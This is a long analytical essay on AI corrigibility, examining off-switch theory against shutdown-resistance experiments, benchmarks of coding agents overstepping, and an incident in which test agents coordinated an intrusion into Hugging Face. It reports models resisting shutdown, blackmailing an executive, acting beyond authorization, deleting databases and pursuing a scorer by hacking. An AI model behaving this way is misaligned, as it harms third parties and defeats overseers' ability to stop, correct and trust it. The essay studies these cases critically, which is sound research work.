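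*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on interrupting AI agents, reports that the study included over 100,000 trials. It also gives a higher peak rate of resistance, 97% for some models even when they were instructed to allow shutdown. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's prompt, and Schlatter and colleagues found more resistance when similar instructions were in the system prompt.

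Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models were confused because the user had asked for two incompatible things and the prompt didn't make clear enough which came first. In a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, they put shutdown above everything else and told the models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared in all three, even when the researchers told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer system, which is where a drive for self-preservation should have shown up most clearly. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

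A one-week replication published by BlueDot supports the factual claims of both sides. It used Schlatter and colleagues' code with o4-mini and a system prompt that asked the model to allow shutdown even if the task was incomplete. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% of the original 1,000. With a version of the DeepMind prompt, it resisted in none of 100 runs, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

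Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from this study that people would struggle to shut down a dangerous AI. The models weren't doing anything harmful, and this was a single study of a single task. The resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it.

The point about harm is strong, because a model finishing a maths quiz has no reason to think that continuing will hurt anyone. The point about Grok 4 holds only with the added instructions, since without them o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in at least 88% of runs. The DeepMind experiments left out Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to stop. Still, the control with the later shutdown is hard to explain if the models were protecting themselves. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, so the two teams disagree more about how worrying the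 resistance is than about its cause.

### What a scheduled shutdown tells the model

In the off-switch game, Rob leaves the switch alone because Alice's use of it would show that she doesn't want what Rob is about to do. Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown script ran after a certain number of questions, whether or not the user still wanted the answers. Rob would learn nothing from such a script, however unsure it was about Alice's wishes, just as it would learn nothing from the random switch that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider.

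Suppose Alice has asked Rob to book a complicated trip, and Rob thinks there is an 80% chance that she still wants it. Finishing the bookings is worth 10 to her if she still wants the trip and −20 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 4. A stop signal from a timer doesn't change the chance that she wants the trip, so finishing is still worth 4 and stopping is worth 0. A Rob that cares only about the trip's value to Alice would disable the timer.

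Now suppose the stop comes from Alice. She stops Rob 90% of the time when she no longer wants the trip and 10% of the time, by mistake, when she does. Her message raises the probability that the trip is unwanted from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx 69\%,$$

and finishing is now worth about −10.8. The same Rob, with the same uncertainty and the same goal, should ignore the timer and obey Alice.

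Resistance to the script doesn't refute the off-switch argument, because a model that resisted may have been unsure what the user wanted and correctly judged that the timer was no evidence about it. However, the prompts may have implied that the user wanted the model to allow shutdown, in which case a good assistant should have given that some weight. A model that ignored an explicit request to allow shutdown, as Grok 4 did in most runs, either misjudged the user's wishes or didn't act on them.

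Compliance after a clear instruction doesn't confirm the argument either. The instruction makes clear that the user would rather have the quiz interrupted than the shutdown script disabled. A model could comply because it is certain of this preference, or because it was trained to follow instructions without estimating the user's goals.

Thorstad makes a related criticism of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad points out that nobody in this setting has yet asked the agent to shut down. He argues that a request would be a credible sign that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome should revise its plans. An agent might also value respecting people's requests as an end in itself. He compares such an agent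 to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

These two reasons for stopping are easy to confuse. An agent that stops because a request is evidence will ignore a request it considers mistaken, while an agent that respects requests as such will still stop. Only the first reason operates in the off-switch game, and neither the quiz nor Thorstad's dog shows which one a language model has.

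In Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" experiments, a person did decide to shut the models down, but the set-up has a different flaw. In one version, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The affair gave the models leverage and also a reason to doubt the executive's judgement, and the theory predicts less deference to an overseer with poor judgement. The theory doesn't recommend blackmail, but the experiments don't show how much the models' opinion of the executive affected their behaviour.

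### Shutdown requests to current models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on a much wider range of tasks. They took records of an AI agent at work, cut each record off at some point, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The records came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding assistants). They planned 63,000 tests across the seven models, using 50 records from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions per record.

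A model may treat a sudden order to stop as a prompt injection, an outsider's attempt to hijack it with planted text. Biyani and colleagues therefore signed each shutdown request cryptographically and let the model check the signature. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance. In an earlier set of runs, the requests were unsigned, and the model could not check who had sent them.

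| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

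These rates are far below those in the maths experiment, and the difference between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6 is especially large. But the signed requests told the model to stop and the accompanying instructions explained how, so the lower rates don't show that newer models are more deferential. The percentages also leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or garbled ones. DeepSeek gave such replies in 20% of the Terminal-Bench tests, so it stopped in only 71.5% of them.

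A forged request is no evidence of what the user wants, so a signature should make a stop request more informative. The large drop in non-compliance for Qwen, Kimi and Fable 5 is consistent with this. But the signed runs also named a trusted operator in advance, and each request included a reminder that the model could check the signature, so any of these changes may have contributed to the drop. In 77% of the unsigned cases of non-compliance, the model carried on without formally postponing or refusing, which doesn't by itself show whether it doubted the sender.

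Biyani and colleagues also hid unsigned stop requests in files and database results that the models read during a task. The right response was to continue the task. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Gemini's high compliance with unsigned requests therefore came with a readiness to stop for almost anyone, whereas the off-switch game describes selective deference.

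The six kinds of request come closer to testing the theory, because they differ in how much evidence they give about whether anyone still wants the work done. The table shows the signed Terminal-Bench results for all seven models combined. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to label the reason given in each non-compliant reply. Multiplying their percentages gives the share of all replies that prioritized the task over the order to stop.

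| Reason given for the stop | Did not comply | Put the task first |
|---|---|---|
| The requesting team has cancelled the task and won't use the changes | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| None, just "Stop now, please" | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Another system is down and needs the resources | 6.1% | 0.3% |
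| A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 6.4% | 3.0% |

The results at the two ends of the table fit the off-switch argument well. The models put the task first only twice after a cancellation, which is direct evidence that nobody wants the work, but about 100 times after a scheduler's signal, which carries no information about whether the work is wanted. In one scheduled-shutdown test on SWE-bench, Kimi confirmed that the request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown, because it had finished the fix but not submitted it. Nothing in the request suggested that the fix was unwanted.

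The scheduler's signal also produced the most task-first replies in the other two datasets, though only narrowly on SWE-chat. The overall non-compliance rates follow a less clear pattern. Direct stops had the highest rate on SWE-chat, at 2.7%, but in almost half of the labelled cases the model agreed to stop and then used the command for postponing. In most of the non-compliant replies to the system failure on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, so it was doubting who sent the request rather than whether the task was worth finishing.

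Biyani and colleagues call the rankings descriptive because the requests differ in several ways at once. The difference between cancellations and scheduler signals also has a simpler explanation. A cancellation withdraws the original instruction, so a model that only follows instructions no longer faces a conflict, whereas a scheduler's signal leaves that instruction in force. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's account therefore predicts the same difference as the off-switch argument, without assuming that the model infers what the user values.

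Another limit of the method is that it tests only how a model responds once a request arrives, whereas in the off-switch game Rob first decides whether to leave Alice able to send one. A model that persuaded its operator never to press the button would get a perfect score. The tests also replay recordings and block the model's commands, so no model had a running process to lose.

### The corrigibility measure in *Utility Engineering*

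Correction can also mean changing what a model values, and the most cited measure of this suggests that more capable models are less deferential. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a normally distributed utility, with its own mean and variance, to each of 500 outcomes. If $d$ is the first outcome's mean minus the second's, and $s^2$ is the sum of their variances, the model chooses the first outcome with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The variance describes inconsistency in the model's choices, not a belief about what anyone else wants.

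One study measured corrigibility by taking pairs of outcomes and writing a new outcome for each pair, a future in which the model's preference between the two has reversed. The severity of a reversal is the gap between the two original utilities. The study then fitted utilities again with the reversals included. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the reversals' severity and their utility. A strongly negative score means that the model tends to assign lower utility to reversals of stronger preferences. Scores fell as models got larger.

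Mazeika and colleagues say that the result doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. There are more basic reasons to doubt that it measures deference. The model isn't told who made the reversals or why, so they resemble the timer more than Alice's veto. If a model prefers curing a disease to receiving a parrot, a future in which it prefers the parrot is worse by its current values and by most people's. A model that would gladly accept a correction from an informed person could still rank that future near the bottom, because the format doesn't let it reply that it depends on who is making the correction.

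Noise may also explain part of the trend with size. Random error pulls a correlation toward zero by a factor of $\sqrt{r_x r_y}$, where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. For illustration, if the true correlation were −0.6 for every model, reliabilities of 0.25 in a small model would give an observed score of −0.15, and reliabilities of 0.8 in a large one would give −0.48. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models grow, so the score could fall even if attitudes to correction stayed the same. The fall might still be real, and comparing models whose preferences are equally consistent would help to settle whether it is.

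### Deference by training or instruction

A language model might accept correction simply because its developer trained it to. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour during the current period of AI development. The relevant chapter, *Being Broadly Safe*, grounds this in the claim that a good person in Claude's position would respect a minimal form of oversight, rather than in Claude's uncertainty about what people want. It asks Claude only to avoid actively undermining appropriately authorized people when they act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop, and does not ask for blind obedience.

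A rule against undermining correction is closer to Carey's position than to Russell's. Carey wanted shutdown to work even when the machine's beliefs about its goal were wrong, and such a rule doesn't depend on the model noticing that it might be mistaken. The reference to correcting Claude's values also suggests that people are unsure whether training produced the right values and want to be able to fix them if it didn't. The off-switch game instead requires the machine to be uncertain about its goal.

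A published rule doesn't show what a model learned from it. But if the training worked, Claude would accept a stop whether or not its activations carried any estimate of the user's goals. We would expect Fable 5's near-perfect compliance with signed requests either from such training or from a model that infers a great deal from a genuine request, so the result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

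Training can make simple agents indifferent to shutdown even if they have no beliefs about people. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button changed how long the game lasted. The reward encouraged an agent to choose at random between longer and shorter games, and to collect as many coins as it could in whichever it got. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. An agent with no preference for a longer game has no reason to resist being switched off, and these agents had no human goal to be uncertain about.

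Thorstad objects that an agent with this indifference would extend a game from two steps to five only about half the time, even if it could collect far more coins by doing so. A real assistant trained this way might give up useful work for no benefit. Deference based on goal uncertainty is supposed to avoid this loss, because the agent stops only when being told to stop is evidence that continuing isn't worthwhile. So the reason a model defers matters in practice, even if both kinds of model stop on request.

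### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Neither the maths experiment nor *ShutdownMod* varied the model's goal uncertainty independently of how informative the stop was. An experiment could do so using Alice's trip. Her messages would make it 80% likely that she still wants the trip in half of the conversations, and 99% likely in the other half. A wanted trip would be worth 10 in the first group and 4.2 in the second, so that finishing is worth about 4 on average in both. Without this adjustment, a difference in compliance might reflect the expected value of the task rather than the uncertainty.

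The stop would have the same wording, signature and authority in every conversation, and only its cause would change. In one version, a timer Alice set last month sends a stop every Friday at five. In the other, she sends the stop after reading the itinerary, and the model has information that she stops 90% of unwanted trips and 10% of wanted ones. The table shows the value of finishing the bookings in each case, compared with 0 for stopping.

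| Before the stop | Value of finishing after the timer's stop | Value of finishing after Alice's stop |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely that she wants the trip | 4.0 | −10.8 |
| 99% likely that she wants the trip | 4.0 | 2.2 |

A model that defers for the reason given in the off-switch game would stop only when it is unsure and Alice has read the itinerary, because finishing is worth more in the other three cases. A model trained to obey any authorized stop would stop in all four. One that respects Alice's considered requests for their own sake would stop for her however confident it was, but might ignore the timer. A model that aims only to complete the task would continue in all four. Real models would probably show mixtures of these patterns, so the experimenters would measure how much the effect of uncertainty on stopping differs between the timer and Alice.

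The scenario would have to describe the stakes without giving a rule for converting them into a choice. A prompt that listed every value and probability would test arithmetic; DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model calculated correctly from stated probabilities but couldn't estimate them. The prompt must also not say which instruction takes priority. Specifying this eliminated resistance in the DeepMind experiments, and it would hide the difference between the explanations here too.

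The experimenters would need to check that the manipulation worked, for example by asking separate copies of the model, before and after the stop, how likely it is that Alice wants the trip. If the stated probability doesn't fall after her stop, the model isn't treating her correction as evidence of what she wants, and any compliance must have another cause. If it falls but the model complies equally often when the timer issues the stop, the model has the right belief but isn't using it to decide whether to comply. Stated probabilities are an imperfect measure of what the activations represent, so this check could miss a belief that affects the model's choice but not its answer.

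In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) distinguishes between a stop as evidence that an agent's goal is wrong and a stop as evidence that the agent is making mistakes in pursuing the right goal. Alice might stop Rob because she no longer wants to travel, or because Rob has booked the wrong dates. An agent that doesn't treat her stop as evidence of either problem, which Clark calls treating its objective as settled, sees oversight only as a risk of interruption. To isolate uncertainty about the goal, the itinerary should therefore be visibly free of errors. A second version with planted errors could test whether models also defer because they doubt their own competence.

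The experiment should also include a choice that *ShutdownMod* leaves out. Before any stop arrives, the model could keep a message channel to Alice open or close it to finish slightly sooner. If the model values what Alice might tell it, it should keep the channel open more often when it is unsure, and less often when the channel can carry only the timer's signal.

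## Caution when the goal is unclear, in training studies and agent incidents

An agent that is unsure what a person wants will be cautious only if its decision rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If Rob can't reach Alice and the hotel gives no refunds, he still maximizes expected value by booking, because the booking is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. A cautious rule scores the booking by one of the worse values Rob considers possible, such as the 20th percentile, which the booking has an 80% chance of exceeding.

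| How Rob scores the booking | If its value lies between −40 and 60 | If its value lies between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10, so Rob books | 40, so Rob books |
| 20th percentile | −20, so Rob does nothing | 10, so Rob books |
| Worst case | −40, so Rob does nothing | −10, so Rob does nothing |

Rob's belief is the same throughout each column, so the caution comes entirely from the rule. In the right-hand column, Rob follows the worst-case rule and gives up a booking worth 40 on average just to avoid a 10% chance of losing at most 10.

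Cautious rules can also remove the reason to ask. Suppose Alice is reachable after all, never errs, and loses 1 by being interrupted. Asking is then worth $\max(U,0)-1$. Scored at any fixed percentile, this is exactly 1 less than the better of booking and doing nothing, so a Rob that scores every option this way never asks, however unsure it is. A designer could avoid this by using the cautious rule only to exclude irreversible actions that Alice hasn't approved, and choosing among the remaining options by their mean. In the left-hand column, Rob would then exclude booking without her approval and ask, because asking is worth 17 on average.

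### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) combines a belief about rewards with a worst-case rule. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot after testing it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer forgot to mention. If the robot optimizes the reward as written, it may drive into the lava, because nothing in the reward reliably penalizes doing so.

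Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward that produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi).$$

Here $w^*$ is the true value of each type of terrain and $\tilde w$ is the value she wrote down. $\tilde\phi$ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses on the test maps when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. The test maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever she writes. Her choice therefore gives no information about lava's value, and the robot remains as uncertain about that value as it was under its prior.

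Suppose a shortcut across lava saves time worth 3, and the robot considers it equally likely that lava is worth −10, 0 or 10. The shortcut is worth 3 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes it. In the worst case the shortcut is worth −7, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise note in their appendix that maximizing expected reward would waste the uncertainty they had worked to infer.

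In their simulations, robots that used the inferred belief to plan for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. This held even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only 50 numerical readings for each square. The advantage was harder to achieve when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

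Unlike planning on the mean, worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer gives one action a value of zero under every hypothesis, the robot chooses that action unless an alternative is better under all of them. Setting the value of the starting position to zero makes an uncertain robot stay where it is. In a preliminary comparison, the robots did best when zero was set to the average of what they had crossed on the test maps. Doing nothing was an obvious reference point for the hotel, but an agent halfway through moving a database may have no harmless default.

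Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list two further limits. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as "a giant pot of gold". The method also fails if the prior excludes anything close to the true reward, the same weakness Milli and Carey found in assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the best use of the robot's belief about the reward would be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

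### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers applied the same idea to language-model training through the reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Developers train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, and with enough training it starts producing replies that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models instead of one and compares three ways of combining their scores.

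Suppose five reward models give one reply scores of 9, 9, 9, 8 and 1, and another reply scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The means are 7.2 and 5.8, so averaging favours the first reply. The worst-case rule compares the lowest scores, 1 and 5, and favours the second. The remaining rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of one half, the results are 2.3 and 5.7, so this rule also favours the second reply.

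According to the 2023 paper, the worst-case rule prevents overoptimization only if at least one model doesn't overestimate the reward. If all five models have learned from the same raters to favor confident replies, they may all give a confidently wrong reply a 9. The lowest score is then 9 and the variance is zero, so neither cautious rule lowers the reply's score. This is another form of Carey's problem, because uncertainty across a set of hypotheses can't reveal an error they all share.

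Ensembles that need less compute may make shared errors more likely. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several small scoring layers on one shared network, instead of training complete copies, and takes the minimum score. But the layers all depend on the same features, so their scores can't differ over something those features leave out. The same paper cites Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that an ensemble on a shared network improved calibration, but that better calibration was only weakly related to performance on summarization. It also mentions a Bayesian reward model that represents uncertainty only in the last layer, which presumably has the same limitation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) likewise aims for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to an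 existing reward model without an ensemble.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still uses the original worst-case and variance rules and describes them as the more effective methods. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a full probability distribution, then derives an adjusted score either by Bayesian averaging or by planning against an adversary who may distort the distribution.

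A standard version of the adversarial calculation shows where a variance penalty comes from. If the reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tau$ sets how costly distortion is for the adversary, the adjusted score is

$$-\tau\log E[e^{-r/\tau}] = \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

A reply with a mean reward of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 5 at $\tau=1$. Changing the sign of the exponent, to $\tau\log E[e^{r/\tau}]$, would raise the score to 9 and favour replies with more uncertain rewards, so a developer can represent uncertainty fully and still train a reckless model.

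Even a cautious reward model doesn't give the finished assistant a belief about its user. The reward models in the ensemble disagree about which replies raters prefer in general, and developers normally discard the ensemble after training. The assistant keeps only a tendency to write the kind of replies that all the reward models scored highly. It might avoid risky bookings because similar replies scored badly, without estimating what Alice wants, and that habit may not extend to requests unlike those in training.

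### Coding agents and vague instructions

Language models that run commands on real computers regularly face irreversible choices. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported case at a company called PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups. The researchers built a benchmark to measure how often agents overstep when an instruction is harmless but incomplete.

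The benchmark has 69 tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool. Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. They ran the agents without requiring them to confirm actions, and compared the files and services before and after each run.

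A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out the model's commands. The table shows the outcomes of all scored runs for five combinations of model and harness. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The remaining runs fit none of the table's categories.

| Harness and model | Completed safely | Overstepped | Asked | Refused or stopped without asking |
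|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

Agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked, so it completed the most tasks safely and also overstepped the most. It would have ranked first in a test that counted only completed tasks.

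The agents responded weakly to missing information and hardly at all to the stakes. As the target went from fully specified to most ambiguous, the share of runs in which agents acted fell from about 71% to 60%. Of the runs in which they acted, the share that ended safely fell from 68% to 9%. Under the escalation threshold formula, a 9% chance of success justifies acting only if a mistake is less than about 1.1 times as bad as asking a question. Moving the task from a contained system to a shared one should have raised the threshold for acting, but the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

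Ji and colleagues caution that this comparison has only two levels. It also relies on wording, so agents may have inspected the simplified test systems and found nothing at risk. But the same pattern appeared in all five combinations, and it is the opposite of what a cautious rule would produce, because a worst-case planner would be most sensitive to the size of the possible damage.

Agents asked more often as the target became more ambiguous, but not steadily more often as the intended action became less clear. Claude Haiku in Claude Code asked in 63% of runs at the second-vaguest level of intent and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with several candidate targets can ask which one the user means, whereas an agent facing vague intent has nothing specific to ask about. If so, asking depends on having an obvious question as well as on being unsure.

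How often a model asks the user questions also depends on the harness. With the same instructions, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. The model's weights were the same in both, so asking rates are a poor measure of what a model believes. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests 48 tasks with different information missing, also finds that the model and harness matter jointly. Changing the harness can help one model complete more tasks and make another complete fewer.

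These were small or mid-range models, and newer ones may behave differently. Real deployments also often have confirmation prompts, although Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. Some of those approvals will be correct, but a prompt protects users only if they reject bad actions more often than good ones.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) goes further and removes the goal altogether. It replaces an agent's task description partway through with the letters "xxxx", and lets the agent either act or ask for information. It samples ten responses at each of 400 points in household, science and shopping simulations. In some responses, the agent noted that the task was missing and continued anyway. The agents could sometimes guess the task from the history of their earlier actions. Even so, an agent that writes that it doesn't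 know its goal and then acts has recognized its uncertainty without letting it determine whether to act or ask.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to isolate each agent. Agents found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

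Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already found the answers another way, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check their method. This belief led to the attack, which METR concludes was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

The agents were therefore uncertain about how the scorer worked, but probably not about what the people running the test wanted. Their instructions specified the permitted method and stated that other methods would fail. METR found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the other agents. If they had known how the scorer worked, they would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could have just submitted the answers they weren't supposed to use.

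Some of the agents' reasoning resembles a value-of-information calculation, with the score as the payoff. One agent cancelled an experiment on the scorer to protect its own result rather than other people's systems. It was already more than 90% confident in its evidence and put the risk that the experiment would spoil its task above 10%.

The agents also deferred, but to one another. They developed conventions for asking others to wait and for vetoing plans, and often followed them. In one case an agent announced a risky step and promised to stop if anyone objected, then went ahead after about 40 seconds of silence. That left little time to object, and the people responsible for the systems weren't consulted.

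OpenAI's explanation is different and puts less emphasis on missing information. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' conduct an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" in its account of the incident.

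The lack of an exit could matter even for an agent that is certain of what people want. Suppose a pass scores 1, while a failed attempt and an honest report that the task is impossible both score 0. A trick with a 1% chance of passing then has an expected score 0.01 higher than stopping, so an agent that considers only the score will keep trying. Giving honest reports a positive score would make stopping more attractive, even if the agent had no beliefs about people's goals.

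Investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the intruder appeared to be pursuing benchmark material and reference solutions. They had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, while METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The same actions can look like a search for answers or a search for the scoring rule, and investigators may not be able to tell which from the actions alone.

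California's attorney general filed the lawsuit on 16 November 2026. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had reported 27 of these incidents publicly. No court has tested the allegations, and a count of incidents is weak evidence about their causes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorized scope

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on how it told users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

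Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, alongside this failure, the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. A model that learns to push through every obstacle may treat a missing permission as another. DeepSeek-v4's results in Ji and colleagues' benchmark show a similar trade-off. The link to persistence is only plausible, however, because OpenAI still planned to investigate what caused the regression, and none of these reports gives a figure for how often the model overstepped.

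The UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

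Arguing that nobody forbade an action treats an omission as permission, as the literal robot does with lava. In inverse reward design, the value of anything the instructions omit is unknown, so a cautious planner avoids it. However, in some of these tests the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so the model had little to be unsure about. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have realized it was in a simulation.

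### Information by routes other than asking

One interpretation of the Hugging Face incident is that an agent unsure of its objective may look for information anywhere it can, including places it has no permission to look. Nobody has tested this explanation. The off-switch game can't represent this behavior, because none of the robot's three moves is to look for information elsewhere.

Suppose Rob can also find out which hotel Alice wants by reading her private messages. Booking the right hotel is worth 10 and interrupting her subtracts 1, so asking is worth 9. If Rob's payoff counts only the hotel and the interruption, reading the messages is worth 10, so Rob reads them. Rob will prefer to ask only if it expects the intrusion to lower Alice's payoff by more than 1. Goal uncertainty gives Rob a reason to learn what Alice wants, but whether it asks her depends on what else it knows about her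 wishes.

It can be appropriate for an agent to look for the answer itself instead of asking. An agent that first checks which of two files is in use, for example, may not need to interrupt anyone. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Ok (2026) had agents predict the effect of each action, list specific ways the prediction might be wrong, and check them using existing information or steps that change nothing. An agent acted only if the checks ruled out every problem it had listed. On difficult tasks in simulated phone and web apps, this method's success rate was higher than the best alternative's by 15 percentage points when the model used its thinking mode and 25 points when it didn't.

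The interpretation only partly fits the Hugging Face agents. They sought information about something they were unsure of, and some risked failing their own tasks to get it for the other agents. But an agent in an assistance game would care about a scorer only as evidence of what people want. These agents wanted to appear to have followed the rules, which suggests they were pursuing the score itself. For an agent with that objective, the scorer is the best source of information, and a person who says "stop" is mostly an obstacle.

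### What incident reports can't establish

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of its beliefs than its actions are, but it may not show what caused its behaviour. An agent might write that the scorer checks transcripts because it is acting on that belief, or it might be repeating what other agents on the board said to justify what it would have done anyway. Distinguishing these requires changing the belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes, which can't be done with an incident that happened only once.

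METR also worked mainly from transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the report can't show how many others had the same doubts and stopped, or whether those that joined were less certain than the rest. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of the activity, and their remit didn't include how the behaviour arose in training.

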